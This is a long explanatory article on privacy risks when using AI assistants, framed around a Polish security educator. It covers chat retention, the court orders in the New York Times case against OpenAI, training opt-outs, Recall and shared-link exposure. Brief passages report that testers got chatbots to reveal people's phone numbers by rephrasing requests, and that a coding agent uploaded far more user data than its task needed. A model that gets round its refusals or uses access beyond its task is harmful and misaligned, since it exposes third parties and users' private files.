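# Mateusz Chrobok on privacy and data leakage when using AI assistants

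## Who Mateusz Chrobok is and what he has said about AI and private data

Mateusz Chrobok is a Polish security educator and consultant who explains computer security, online fraud and artificial intelligence to a general audience, mostly through YouTube and podcasts. Some of his work covers AI assistants, which are chatbots such as ChatGPT that answer requests and may read files or act in connected accounts. People use them for help with medical questions, contracts, source code and family problems, and what they type or upload normally goes to the company that runs the service. Since 2024, Chrobok has discussed several times what happens to this data once the company has it.

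### Work and audience

Circle's *Mateusz Chrobok*, a profile in a directory of online courses and communities, describes him as a security and AI consultant in Katowice who has worked on mobile security at Samsung's research institute in Poland and advised businesses on information security. Infoshare's *Mateusz Chrobok*, a speaker page from the Polish technology conference, lists him in 2024 as head of fraud intelligence at Nethone and security officer at Air Space Intelligence. It also lists MC Media, a company he had been building since 2021 to make explainer videos and webinars.

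The 2026 version of Infoshare's *Mateusz Chrobok* no longer lists either job and gives more prominence to his teaching. It describes him as the head of several businesses, the creator of a teaching platform called Uczmnie (Polish for "teach me") and a co-creator of the AI course AI_Devs. It also lists over 170,000 subscribers for his YouTube channel, up from over 110,000 in the 2024 version. Circle's August 2026 profile lists more than 42,000 followers but does not name the platform, so its figure does not necessarily conflict with the other two.

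Chrobok publishes a podcast in Polish, *Mateusz Chrobok*, and one in English, *The MattChrobok's Podcast*. The English episodes often repeat Polish ones. His Polish episode on the end of Skype is dated 19 March 2025, while the English counterpart is dated 11 April. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast The MattChrobok’s Podcast* lists more than a dozen other English episodes under that same day, evidently because they were uploaded in bulk. He may therefore have made a point in Polish weeks before the date of the English episode.

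### Four things that can happen to a prompt

A prompt is anything a user gives the assistant, such as typed text, a file, an image or code. Warnings about AI and privacy tend not to distinguish between four things that can happen to a prompt.

The provider stores each conversation for a length of time called retention. This can continue after the user presses "delete", because deleting a chat from the screen and erasing it from the company's servers are separate operations. In 2025, a US court order stopped ChatGPT from deleting users' history when they asked (Tech Policy Lab, *ChatGPT court order raises important questions, Co-Director says*, 2025).

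The provider may also use the prompt for training. The conversation then becomes one of a huge number of examples used to adjust the model's internal numbers, and the model contains no single record of it that anyone could find and erase. One worry is that a model will later repeat something it was trained on. The New York Times alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI's models can output its content word for word, partly from training data, according to the software developer Simon Willison in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*. The allegation concerns published articles rather than private chats, so it illustrates the worry but doesn't show how often models repeat users' conversations.

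Storage and training use are independent, so a person can turn off training and still have every conversation stored on a server. OpenAI made this point when it answered questions about the court order, in answers that CentrumXP's *The New York Times zada ujawnienia rozmow uzytkownikow z ChatGPT* reproduces in Polish. It told business customers that it did not train on their data by default and that the order would not change this. It told consumers that they still controlled whether their chats were used for training.

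Disclosure is a separate risk, in which the provider gives the prompt to someone else, by choice or because the law requires it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that if a user tells ChatGPT about sensitive matters and a lawsuit follows, "we could be required to produce that" (quoted in ITC.ua's *OpenAI boss conversations with ChatGPT can be used as evidence in court*). He added that the confidentiality a client has with a lawyer does not extend to a chatbot.

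Lastly, a fault or a user's mistake can unintentionally expose the prompt to outsiders. The best-known example involves shared links, web addresses that let other people open a copy of a conversation. 404 Media's *Google Is Exposing Peoples’ ChatGPT Secrets* reported that Google had indexed nearly 100,000 ChatGPT conversations. According to TechStuff's *Nothing’s private, even conversations with ChatGPT*, the users had made the chats public themselves, often without realising it, through a share feature that OpenAI has since withdrawn.

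"Data leakage" can broadly mean data reaching people or systems its owner did not intend, which covers the last two and, for many users, training as well. The remedies differ. Keeping data for less time leaves less for a court to demand or a fault to expose. Opting out of training doesn't reduce either risk, and it would not have helped the people whose shared chats appeared in Google.

### His record on the subject, 2024 to 2026

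Chrobok's earliest dated discussion of AI and private data is a half-hour talk at infoShare on 23 May 2024. Its Polish title translates as "Data and AI: Monetisation, Privacy and Digital Identity in the New Era of Technology". The title shows that he was connecting AI with privacy and the monetisation of personal data a year before the episodes described below. Infoshare lists the title, time and stage but gives no summary, so his arguments and any advice he gave can't be determined from the listing.

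In spring 2025 he turned to what goes into AI models. An English short called "Meta Pirates", which My Podcast Data dates to 11 April, has tags for Meta's Llama 3 model and for LibGen, a pirate library. Its one-line description is a complaint about books and copyright: "Stealing is okay - just become a corporation first." He turned to personal data on 26 May, introducing a short in *The MattChrobok's Podcast* with the words "Train with Meta, whether you want it or not". Its tags include "rodo", the Polish abbreviation for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The wording makes it fairly clear that his objection is about consent.

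Three weeks later, on 18 June, he covered data retention in a 64-second short titled "ChatGPT Will Keep Your Conversations". Chrobok wrote that chats had until then disappeared after 30 days and that OpenAI "was just forced to change the rules of the game". He thus attributed the change to a cause outside the company. A third short, on 18 August, covered Microsoft Recall, which he described as a function that takes screenshots "of absolutely everything you do on your PC".

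Those three shorts are his most direct dated statements on AI and private data. The podcast page has only a sentence or so of description, some tags and one or two links for each; any reasoning or advice he gave is in the recording. A description can show that he raised a subject and often what he thought of it, but it is too weak as evidence to credit him with any particular instruction to users.

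It is harder to tell how much of his 2026 output concerns privacy when using AI assistants. A question-and-answer episode from 11 January covers 28 questions in under 18 minutes, and its chapter list gives only their numbers. His linked sources include a report on malicious language models and Have I Been Pwned, a service for checking whether one's details have appeared in a known breach. Private data evidently came up, but the episode notes do not connect it to AI assistants. In the same month he published shorts in both languages about Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company. In the English description, he mocks it for having "decided to strip women". That is a serious abuse of other people's pictures, but a separate issue from what happens to a user's own prompts.

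He returned to Infoshare on 21 May 2026 with another half-hour talk, "When AI Does whatever it wants". Infoshare lists only the title, which suggests a talk about AI systems acting beyond their instructions. An assistant with access to someone's mailbox could leak data that way, but the title doesn't show whether Chrobok discussed this.

### How he builds an episode

In his longer episodes, he takes a case from the news or a conference, works through it in short chapters, and finishes with one called "Co Robić i Jak Żyć?" ("What To Do And How To Live?"). The show notes include a list of links and, nearly always, a relevant cartoon from the web comic *xkcd*.

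An episode from January 2025 follows this pattern. It covers Volkswagen and the location data of its cars, and is based on a talk given in German at the Chaos Computer Club's congress. My Podcast Data's *Mateusz Chrobok* reproduces the episode's notes, which link to the talk, its recording and the report in *Der Spiegel*. The practical chapter takes up about the last two minutes of the nearly eighteen-minute episode.

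Listeners can use the links to check what Chrobok says, but he doesn't necessarily endorse everything he links to. His December 2025 episode covered "Chat Control", the popular name for an EU proposal to scan private messages for child abuse material. In the notes, he linked to a campaign against the proposal, the legal text and a statement by Poland's digital ministry, and he is very unlikely to agree with all three.

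He is also willing to question alarming reports. When news outlets reported in June 2025 that 16 billion passwords had leaked from Google, Apple and Facebook, Chrobok repeated the claim and then told readers that "it's not so easy". This counts in his favour as a guide to privacy stories, many of which are exaggerated.

Chrobok's three 2025 shorts on AI and private data run for about a minute each, and their notes list no chapters, not even the closing one on what to do, which is the part of this format that would help a user most. The practical chapters appear in longer episodes on car location data, Chat Control and the messaging app Telegram. The episode closest to office life is a 17-minute English one from April 2025, in which Chrobok asks whether an employer can inspect its staff's network traffic, whether encryption prevents it and whether it is legal. One chapter is headed "Leak",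 and the links include an introduction to data loss prevention, software that companies use to stop confidential material from leaving their networks. None of the notes mention AI.

### Warnings about bad answers

Many of Chrobok's warnings about AI are not about privacy, though they are easy to quote as if they were. On 15 August 2025, he wrote "ChatGPT is NOT your doctor!" above a short, adding that this needed repeating until it stuck. That warning is about wrong answers, which can be harmful even if the conversation stays private. Double-checking with a physician addresses that danger, but it doesn't stop the conversation from later coming out in court, even if the chatbot's advice was excellent.

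A person who describes symptoms to a chatbot runs both risks at once, which is probably why people confuse the two. In January 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a section of the service for conversations about health and well-being. Chrobok responded on 23 January by recalling his earlier sermon and joking that ChatGPT apparently had "a second opinion". The description of his recording covers only whether a chatbot should act as a doctor, though the recording itself may also discuss how long OpenAI would keep such conversations and who might see them. A Polish short from 9 January, which Chrobok tagged with ChatGPT and OpenAI, similarly warns viewers to be careful whom they ask for advice.

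### What he sells

Chrobok criticises AI's failures but does not oppose the technology. On 16 March 2025 he published an episode about AI failures: a Halloween parade in Dublin that an AI-written web page had invented, lawyers who filed made-up court cases, and a mushroom guide that reportedly led to a family being poisoned. He jokingly offered the episode to AI sceptics, whom he says he sometimes affectionately calls flat-earthers, as proof that "this whole AI" is good for nothing. An advertisement for AI_Devs, a course he co-created, appears directly above that line, with a link whose tracking code includes the Polish word for blunders.

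His teaching business covers both AI and security. Circle's *Uczmnie* lists video courses on AI safety, secure communication, phone security and home servers; e-books on prompt engineering (writing effective prompts) and ethical hacking; a newsletter; and a closed support group that course participants can use for two months. The listing is aimed at parents, professionals and small-business owners, and promises to teach them, among other things, to use AI tools safely.

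So he earns money both when people worry about security and when they take up AI. Together, these interests give him a reason to advise people to learn to use AI carefully rather than avoid it altogether. That advice may well be right, and nothing in his descriptions of OpenAI, Meta or Microsoft suggests that he distorts facts to support it. But someone deciding whether to put a medical file or a client's contract into an assistant should know that his living depends partly on people using such tools.

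His show notes also reveal smaller interests. The Chat Control notes recommend a server-hosting service, and by the end of 2025 the Polish notes linked to his page on Patronite, where supporters can pay him. He can be open about such ties. He began an episode of 28 December 2025, about the Web Summit conference in Lisbon, by explaining that the European Union had invited him there as a "Digital Ambassador". The episode later discussed EU rules for large technology companies.

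## Three cases he publicised: stored chats, model training and screen capture

### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

Chrobok's June 2025 short was about the copyright lawsuit that the New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The newspaper, later joined by other publishers, wanted ChatGPT's output logs, the stored records of conversations, as evidence that the chatbot reproduced its articles. In January 2025 the publishers complained to the court that OpenAI was deleting some of these logs.

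The magistrate judge, Ona Wang, at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything and asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats of users who had requested deletion. Four months later, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) noted that OpenAI still had not said whether it would take such steps without an order, and that the publishers' figures suggested a significant volume of deleted chats. Her order of 13 May directed OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even at a user's request or under a privacy law. OpenAI asked her to reconsider and she declined within days, according to *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, by Maatman, Donoho and Ryan of the law firm Duane Morris.

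OpenAI put the chats it kept under the order in a separate store that only a small legal and security team could open. The order did not give the newspaper access to anyone's chats. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) lists the accounts affected: ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, plus customers of its API, the channel through which other companies' software uses its models. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu were exempt, as were API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI never stores the prompts. Team was a business plan, so a company paying for work accounts could still fall under the order.

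Chrobok's statement that "up until now the chats were deleted after 30 days" is wrong for most chats. Under the policy OpenAI described that same month, the 30 days began when a user deleted a chat or an account, so ordinary chats that nobody deleted had no expiry date. OpenAI's current help page, *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, gives the same rule. Temporary chats, which are kept out of the user's history, do have a limit that requires no action by the user. OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, according to its *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* page. API logs also normally expired after 30 days.

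He was right about the main point, that OpenAI had been forced to keep chats it had promised to erase. For consumers, the change affected deleted and temporary chats, presumably the ones people most wanted gone.

The duty lasted about four and a half months. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated 9 October, ended it retroactively as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, so the court no longer required it to hold the deleted chats of most of Chrobok's Polish viewers. Under the agreement, OpenAI also continues to preserve the logs of accounts in any region that are linked to web domains on a list the publishers supplied. Most of those domains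 have the names of news sites.

OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would keep data from users elsewhere for the period from April to September of that year. The period begins before the order, probably because chats that users deleted in the second half of April were still within their 30 days when the order arrived. OpenAI added that it would not give this data to the Times or the court "at this time".

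### The chats that OpenAI did hand over

The publishers' lawyers did get users' conversations, but from an earlier period. OpenAI explained in *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) that the court case now concerned a random sample of 20 million consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample excluded business and API customers.

The two sides give different accounts of how that number was reached. OpenAI says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. According to The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI July 9 2026* (2026), the publishers asked for a sample of 120 million and then accepted, as a first step, the 20 million OpenAI had proposed. OpenAI later offered to search the sample and hand over only conversations that might contain Times articles. The publishers refused, and Wang ordered the company to produce the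 whole sample with identifying details removed. On 5 January 2026 a district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her decision, finding that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the chats, as reported in MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

OpenAI had already produced a version of the sample on 15 December, in which an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions. Wang called the volume "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo the work with fewer redactions, according to *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026). The publishers received a less redacted version on 22 January.

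The Times's outside lawyers and their technical consultants are allowed to read these conversations but not to publish them. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says the company masked personal information and restricted copying and printing. Masking works best on names, phone numbers and passwords. A long account of a family dispute or a rare illness could still identify someone after the names are removed, though there is no sign that anyone in this case has tried to identify a user.

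This sample is also the best evidence against the 30-day claim, because in 2025 OpenAI could still draw on conversations from ChatGPT's first weeks in 2022. Deleting a chat early would probably have kept it out of the sample, but waiting for it to expire would not have.

On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These logs too were anonymous, and the parties still had to settle the privacy safeguards, Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) reported the next day in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*. In May OpenAI told the publishers that the largest set, 78 million conversations, had been available for them to inspect since April 2025.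 The New York Times and its fellow plaintiffs find this hard to reconcile with OpenAI's long fight against producing the set. If OpenAI is right, opposing lawyers had access to these chats two months before Chrobok's short.

It is also unclear how fully OpenAI obeyed the original order. In their July 2026 request for sanctions, the publishers allege that the company went on deleting logs after 13 May 2025 and had to replace over a million conversations in the 20 million sample as a result. They quote Wang saying in February that there was "an ongoing issue about how and whether" OpenAI had complied. *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesman calling the publishers' claims "blatantly false allegations". If the publishers are right, Chrobok's title, "ChatGPT Will Keep Your Conversations", described the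 court's order more accurately than OpenAI's conduct.

In early November 2026 the publishers in the lawsuit were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which can decide issues without a trial, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). The general duty to keep newly deleted chats ended more than a year ago, so the short's headline is now out of date.

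### Meta's training on European posts

Chrobok published "Train with Meta, whether you want it or not" on 26 May 2025, one day before Meta was due to start training its AI models on EU users' data. The plan, which Meta had announced in April, covered adults' public posts and comments on Facebook and Instagram, as well as messages people sent to Meta AI, the company's assistant. Meta said it would exclude private messages between friends and family and the accounts of people under 18.

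Meta already stored the posts and began using them for a new purpose, with no court or outside company involved in moving the data. A caption on a holiday photo from 2012, written for friends but left public, could become training text for a language model.

Meta relied on "legitimate interest" rather than asking for consent. This ground in the GDPR allows a company to use personal data for its own purposes unless people's rights outweigh them. People can object to such use, and Meta sent users notifications and emails with a link to an objection form. It promised to honour objections. Timing mattered because an objection can keep posts out of future training but can't remove them from a model already trained on them.

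The Verbraucherzentrale of North Rhine-Westphalia, a German consumer organisation, requested an emergency injunction to stop the plan. The Higher Regional Court in Cologne rejected the request on 23 May, three days before Chrobok's short. After a preliminary review, the judges accepted that Meta could rely on legitimate interest, partly because the posts were already public and users could object. Ireland's data protection authority, which supervises Meta in the EU, had also decided that week not to block the training, after Meta made changes. The Cologne ruling dealt only with the emergency request, so it did not settle whether the training was lawful.

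The Austrian privacy group noyb, founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, had sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter earlier in May. Noyb argued that Meta should ask users for permission first, and that even if only a small share agreed, the company would have enough text for its AI to learn European languages. This argument challenges the weakest part of Meta's case, the claim that training required treating silence as permission.

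Taken literally, Chrobok's phrase "whether you want it or not" is wrong. On 26 May, users still had a day to opt out by filling in the form before training began. The phrase may lead people to conclude that they can do nothing, and his description does not mention the form.

The line is still fair as a complaint about the default. An opt-out works only for people who notice the message, understand it and act on it, and many people ignore notifications from social networks. It also doesn't protect everyone whose data is involved. Meta acknowledged that it might still process information about people who had objected, or who had never used its products, if someone else mentioned them in a post or shared a picture of them. If a woman has never had a Facebook account and her cousin posts publicly about her divorce, "whether you want it or not" is close to true for her, because she has no account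 through which to object to the post becoming training material.

### Microsoft Recall

Chrobok's August 2025 short is about Recall, a Windows feature for Copilot+ PCs, which are newer computers with a chip for AI tasks. Recall saves an image of the screen every few seconds as the content changes and makes the text and pictures searchable. For example, someone who read about a blue sofa last week but forgot where can search for it.

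Microsoft's first design for Recall caused an outcry in 2024. Microsoft planned to switch the feature on by default, and security researchers found that Recall kept the text it extracted in a database that malware running under the user's account could read. Microsoft delayed the release and rebuilt the feature. In the version it released widely in April 2025, the user has to turn on screenshot saving and set up Windows Hello, which unlocks a computer with a face, fingerprint or PIN. Recall encrypts the screenshots, keeps them on the computer and processes them in an isolated part of the system. Microsoft says it doesn't receive them or use them for training.

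Recall skips private browsing windows in the main browsers and any apps and websites the user adds to a list. A filter that is on by default also tries to avoid saving passwords, card numbers and identity numbers. Chrobok's phrase "absolutely everything" is therefore an exaggeration, and his description omits that the user must switch Recall on.

The filter is the least reliable of these protections. The technology journalist Avram Piltch tested a preview version for Tom's Hardware in December 2024. Recall didn't capture the payment pages of two online shops, but it saved a card number and a password typed into Notepad, and a social security number entered in a loan application. When Piltch tested the released version for The Register in August 2025, just before Chrobok's short, the filter still missed some passwords and card numbers. These small tests by one journalist can't show how often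 the filter fails in ordinary use, but they show that nobody should rely on it to recognise every secret on the screen.

If Recall's filter misses a card number, the screenshot stays on the owner's machine, where the likely threats are malware, a thief who knows the PIN or a partner who shares the computer. A card number typed into a chatbot such as ChatGPT goes to the provider's servers, where encryption on the user's laptop doesn't protect it, the provider's retention rules apply and a court can order the company to keep it.

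If Recall is running while someone uses a chatbot in an ordinary browser window, it can save the conversation as it appears on the screen. Deleting the chat from the chatbot's website doesn't delete this local copy. Recall can save other people's messages in the same way. In May 2025, the makers of the messaging app Signal changed its Windows version to block screenshots by default, because a sender can't know whether the recipient has Recall turned on.

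### When personal data comes back in an answer

Chrobok's complaint about Meta concerned the data used to train a model, while a 2026 MIT Technology Review investigation looked at personal details that chatbots reveal in their answers. RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude leak personal data* (2026) summarises the investigation. An Israeli engineer began receiving WhatsApp messages from strangers who wanted help with a payment app. They sent him screenshots in which Google's Gemini appeared to give his number as the company's support line. The only known public source for the number was a comment he had left on the question-and-answer site Quora 11 years earlier.

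In another case, a graduate student at the University of Washington asked Gemini about a colleague's research, and the answer included a private phone number the colleague had once given when registering for a technology workshop. Gizmodo journalist Matt Novak got ChatGPT to produce his old phone number and a home address from ten years before, which had appeared in a 2016 document from the US Federal Trade Commission.

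A chatbot can produce a real phone number in two ways. It may have memorised the number during training, or it may search the web while composing its answer and copy the number from a page it finds. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and other researchers got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to output names, phone numbers and email addresses from its training data, including some that had appeared in only one document. But most assistants can now search the web, and a search can turn up pages like an old Quora comment or a government PDF. RBC-Ukraine describes Novak's details as retrieved from the PDF, which fits a live search better than memorisation. The published details don't show which happened in the two Gemini cases.

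The engineer's case also involved an error, because the number was real but had nothing to do with the payment company. Chatbots also sometimes give the number of a different person with the same name. A model can therefore cause a privacy problem by getting a fact wrong, even if the number comes from a public page.

The three people's details came from a public comment, a registration form and an official document, and none of the three is reported to have exposed a number by typing it into a chatbot. The cases are therefore weak evidence that a model will repeat one user's private conversation to another. They are still relevant to Meta's plan, because they show how text that people posted publicly and forgot can reach strangers who would never have searched for it.

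How to remove a phone number depends on how the chatbot got it. If the chatbot found it by searching, removing the page can cut off the source, although copies may remain elsewhere. If the model memorised it, deleting the page doesn't change the existing model, and the company has to block the answer or train a new version without the number. Chatbots usually refuse a direct request for someone's phone number, but testers got around this by rephrasing the request, for example as a search for an expert's contact details. OpenAI has a form for requesting removal of personal information but reserves the right to refuse without giving a reason. Because of the GDPR, Google handles such requests mainly for people in the EU and the UK, so Chrobok's Polish audience has an option that many other users lack.

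## What a person should check before sending private data

Chrobok's episode notes contain no checklist for using AI assistants, so the steps below come from other sources. Their order matters because the first two limit what data the user sends, while the later ones depend on a company keeping its promises.

### 1. Decide whether the task needs personal data

Many tasks don't require private data. Someone who doesn't understand a clause in a lease can paste the clause without the names of the landlord and tenant. But in a custody dispute, the story itself is private.

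In *Nie przekazuj AI swoich danych* ("Don't give AI your data"), Poland's state patient portal advises patients to share health data only through the health service's official tools. It says that patients who still want to use an AI tool should give it only material without personal data, and that anyone who doubts an app is safe should not use it.

The portal is right that medical confidentiality doesn't bind a chatbot, but its claim that the GDPR doesn't apply to AI tools is wrong about the companies that run them. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, the law professor Theodore Christakis (2026) explains that the GDPR, including its right to have personal data erased, applies to chatbot providers operating in Europe. A Polish user therefore has more rights than the portal suggests.

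Holding back one's own data doesn't stop relatives or colleagues from sending it.

### 2. Remove what the task does not need

Suppose a woman receives a letter with her blood-test results. It contains her name, her address, the date of the test and her PESEL, the Polish national identification number. She wants to understand the results before seeing her doctor. The quickest way is to upload a photo of the letter, but that sends everything on it, perhaps including the doctor's name and the laboratory's sample number. She could instead type:

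> A woman in her forties has these blood results, with the laboratory's normal range in brackets: haemoglobin 10.8 g/dl (12.0–16.0), MCV 74 fl (80–100), ferritin 6 µg/l (13–150). What could explain them together, and what should she ask her doctor?

Her name and address don't affect the answer. Her age and sex do, but she can write "a woman in her forties" instead of giving her PESEL, which encodes both. She can leave out the date unless she is comparing two tests, and then "three months apart" is enough. She should keep the normal ranges because they differ between laboratories.

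Typing the numbers is also safer than drawing black boxes over a PDF, which can leave the text readable underneath. A file name may contain her surname, too.

The shorter prompt doesn't make her anonymous to the provider. If she is signed in, the company can connect it to her email address, and her earlier chats may mention her town or employer. Anyone with the laboratory's records could also search for a patient with exactly these three values, and a full panel of twenty would make the match much easier. The shorter prompt does protect her identity from someone who sees only the text, such as a reviewer or a stranger who finds the chat online, but she can lose that protection if she reveals identifying details when answering the assistant's follow-up questions.

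### 3. Choose the service and the account

A model that runs on the user's own computer doesn't need to send the prompt to a provider. Christakis points out that such models are usually less capable than the commercial services and need hardware and skills that most people lack. Apple's compromise, according to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026), is to handle the requests it can on the device and send harder ones to servers where Apple says it cannot see the content. This arrangement doesn't cover requests that the user passes on to ChatGPT.

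Meta claims a much wider right to use conversations with Meta AI to personalise content and advertising, although it says it excludes topics such as health and religion from ad targeting. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek (2026) stores users' data in China and tells users not to submit sensitive personal data.

Paying for a personal subscription doesn't normally turn off training, because free and paid personal accounts both come under consumer terms. Business accounts have different rules, and the employer may be able to see the chats.

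An assistant with access to files may send more than its user intended. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) describes a test in which Grok Build, a coding tool from the company formerly called xAI, uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. Elon Musk promised to delete all user data uploaded until then. A carefully worded prompt about a blood test does little to protect privacy if the assistant can open the folder containing the original letter.

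Other companies may also receive data through trackers, pieces of code on a website that report visits to advertising or analytics firms. In May 2026, researchers at the IMDEA Networks institute in Madrid published LeakyLM, a study of trackers in ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity. The institute's announcement, *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (2026), explains that the trackers could receive chat titles and the web addresses of conversations, along with identifiers that might link the conversations to a real person. Grok also exposed the wording of some messages to TikTok's tracker.

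In a critique also titled *LeakyLM*, the blogger ndurner objects that the researchers made this sound worse than their evidence supports. A tracker could have used a leaked address to open the conversation only with Grok and some Perplexity set-ups. The researchers called their findings preliminary and had no evidence that any tracker had read a chat. But they did observe ChatGPT sending chat titles to Google Analytics for logged-in free users, even if those users had refused optional cookies. A title like "Low ferritin and anaemia" would reveal much of what was in the woman's letter, even to a tracker that couldn't open the chat.

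xAI had not replied to the researchers when they published. Perplexity removed Meta's tracker in early April, days after the filing of a US class action. OpenAI and xAI have general statements on the subject, though neither wrote them in reply to the study. OpenAI says it does not share ChatGPT conversations with advertisers. xAI (2025) said it did not share users' data with third parties for marketing or advertising, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's tracker receiving links to Grok chats.

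*Tracking Conversations* (2026), a wider study by Jazlan, Wang and colleagues, found stronger evidence that outside companies receive the text itself. Of the 20 chatbots tested, 17 shared information with at least one outside company, and three sent readable snippets of prompts and answers to Microsoft Clarity, a service that lets website owners replay visitors' sessions. The researchers saw no leaks of content or identity in private mode, but the Madrid team warned that private mode did not prevent the transmissions it had found. Refusing optional cookies is worthwhile but, according to the Madrid team, not always enough.

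### 4. Check the training and retention settings

Christakis compared the policies and settings of five services in February 2026. All five allowed some use of consumer chats to improve their models unless the user took steps to prevent it. The table combines his comparison with the companies' own documents.

| Service | How to stop training on new chats | What happens to a deleted chat |
|---|---|---|
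| ChatGPT | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Deletion within 30 days, except for security or legal reasons or if OpenAI has already de-identified it |
| Gemini | Turn off "Keep Activity" | Any copy that human reviewers have seen remains for up to three years |
| Claude | Turn off "Help Improve Claude" | Deletion within 30 days, but up to two years for chats flagged as breaking the rules |
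| Grok | Turn off "Improve the model"; Grok on X has a separate setting | Deletion within 30 days, with exceptions similar to ChatGPT's |
| DeepSeek | Use the opt-out in the account settings | No fixed period; DeepSeek generally keeps prompts while the account exists |

Christakis could not find a clear description of where DeepSeek's opt-out was. According to a guide by DeleteMe, which sells privacy services, it is in the settings. Christakis's account of the other services is still largely accurate. Anthropic (2026) introduced 30-day retention for its most powerful models in June, but this did not change the terms for consumer accounts.

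Turning off training has different side effects in ChatGPT and Gemini. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, users can turn off training and keep their chat history. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) ties training to chat history. With Keep Activity off, Google stores new chats for only 72 hours, and Gemini loses access to some connected services, such as Google Workspace. Someone who wants to return to a conversation a week later therefore has to leave the setting on, but they can shorten the automatic deletion period from 18 months to three.

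Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* explains that if a Claude user allows training, the company may keep de-identified data for up to five years. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training.

If a ChatGPT user presses thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out. Grok's opt-out has a similar exception. Even with Keep Activity off, sending feedback on Gemini gives Google the last 24 hours of chats, which it may keep for up to three years. It is best not to rate answers in a private conversation.

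Every provider Christakis examined reserves the right to let people read some chats, for example to investigate abuse, even if the user has opted out of training. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers.

Temporary chats are the better choice for a single sensitive question. Google keeps them for 72 hours, and OpenAI and xAI may keep them for up to 30 days. None of the three companies trains on them. In ChatGPT, the user should also turn off personalisation when starting the chat. Otherwise the assistant can use its memory, which stores facts about the user from earlier conversations.

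Memory has its own setting, which can affect the ads a person sees. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing ads in the US on its free and cheapest paid plans. Christakis found that ad personalisation was on by default and, if memory was also on, used past chats and stored memories to choose ads. OpenAI can personalise ads this way without giving the conversation to the advertiser. Google says it doesn't currently use Gemini chats to show ads.

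The option to turn off training probably gets more attention than it deserves. Christakis cites an experiment in which researchers got Gemini 2.5 to reproduce 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book. But a famous book is likely to appear many times in the training data, and the researchers knew what words to start with. An outsider trying to extract someone's private chat usually wouldn't know them. There appear to be few publicly documented cases of chatbots repeating identifiable private conversations. Turning training off is still sensible, especially where it is free, but stored copies of chats are the more immediate risk. A court can override a company's promise to delete them, as happened to OpenAI in 2025.

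### 5. Review shared links and delete old chats

Anyone with the link to a shared chat can usually open it without logging in. Search engines find pages with programs called crawlers, which mainly follow links from other pages. If a crawler reaches the shared chat and the service hasn't marked the page as off limits to crawlers, the search engine can add the text to its index. Strangers can then find the chat by searching for words in it.

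ChatGPT users had to opt in to make a shared chat discoverable, and a note warned them that it could appear in search results. Nolan (2025), in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot*, reported that Google had indexed over 4,500 ChatGPT chats. According to 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*, a researcher later collected nearly 100,000. They included what appeared to be non-disclosure agreements and conversations about relationship problems, as well as many requests for LinkedIn posts.

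Search engines indexed more than 370,000 Grok chats. Nolan found that Grok automatically published shared links on its own website and left them open to search engines, with no warning beside the share button. Some users may only have wanted to email a conversation to themselves. xAI's help page did mention that a chat could be indexed if the user posted the link publicly, for example on social media.

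These exposures had different causes. Someone who posts a link on a public forum has chosen to publish the chat. Many ChatGPT users had agreed to something they did not understand, and OpenAI admitted that the feature created "too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things". Reading the warning could have protected them. Grok users had chosen to create a link, but xAI's design made it public, so they had to avoid the share button to keep a chat private. A technical fault could expose chats that nobody had shared, so neither precaution would help against it.

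*Chatbot Confessions*, a 2026 study by Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues in the *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies* (PoPETs), examined what people had revealed in such chats. In August 2025 the researchers collected shared ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini conversations that search engines had indexed and web archives had preserved. They analysed only the users' messages from 100,342 conversations.

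Software first searched for data with a recognisable format, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and replaced it with coded placeholders. A language model then looked for details that depend on context, such as a mention of an illness, and checked whether several individually harmless facts could together identify someone. It scored each conversation on how sensitive, identifying and exposed the information was.

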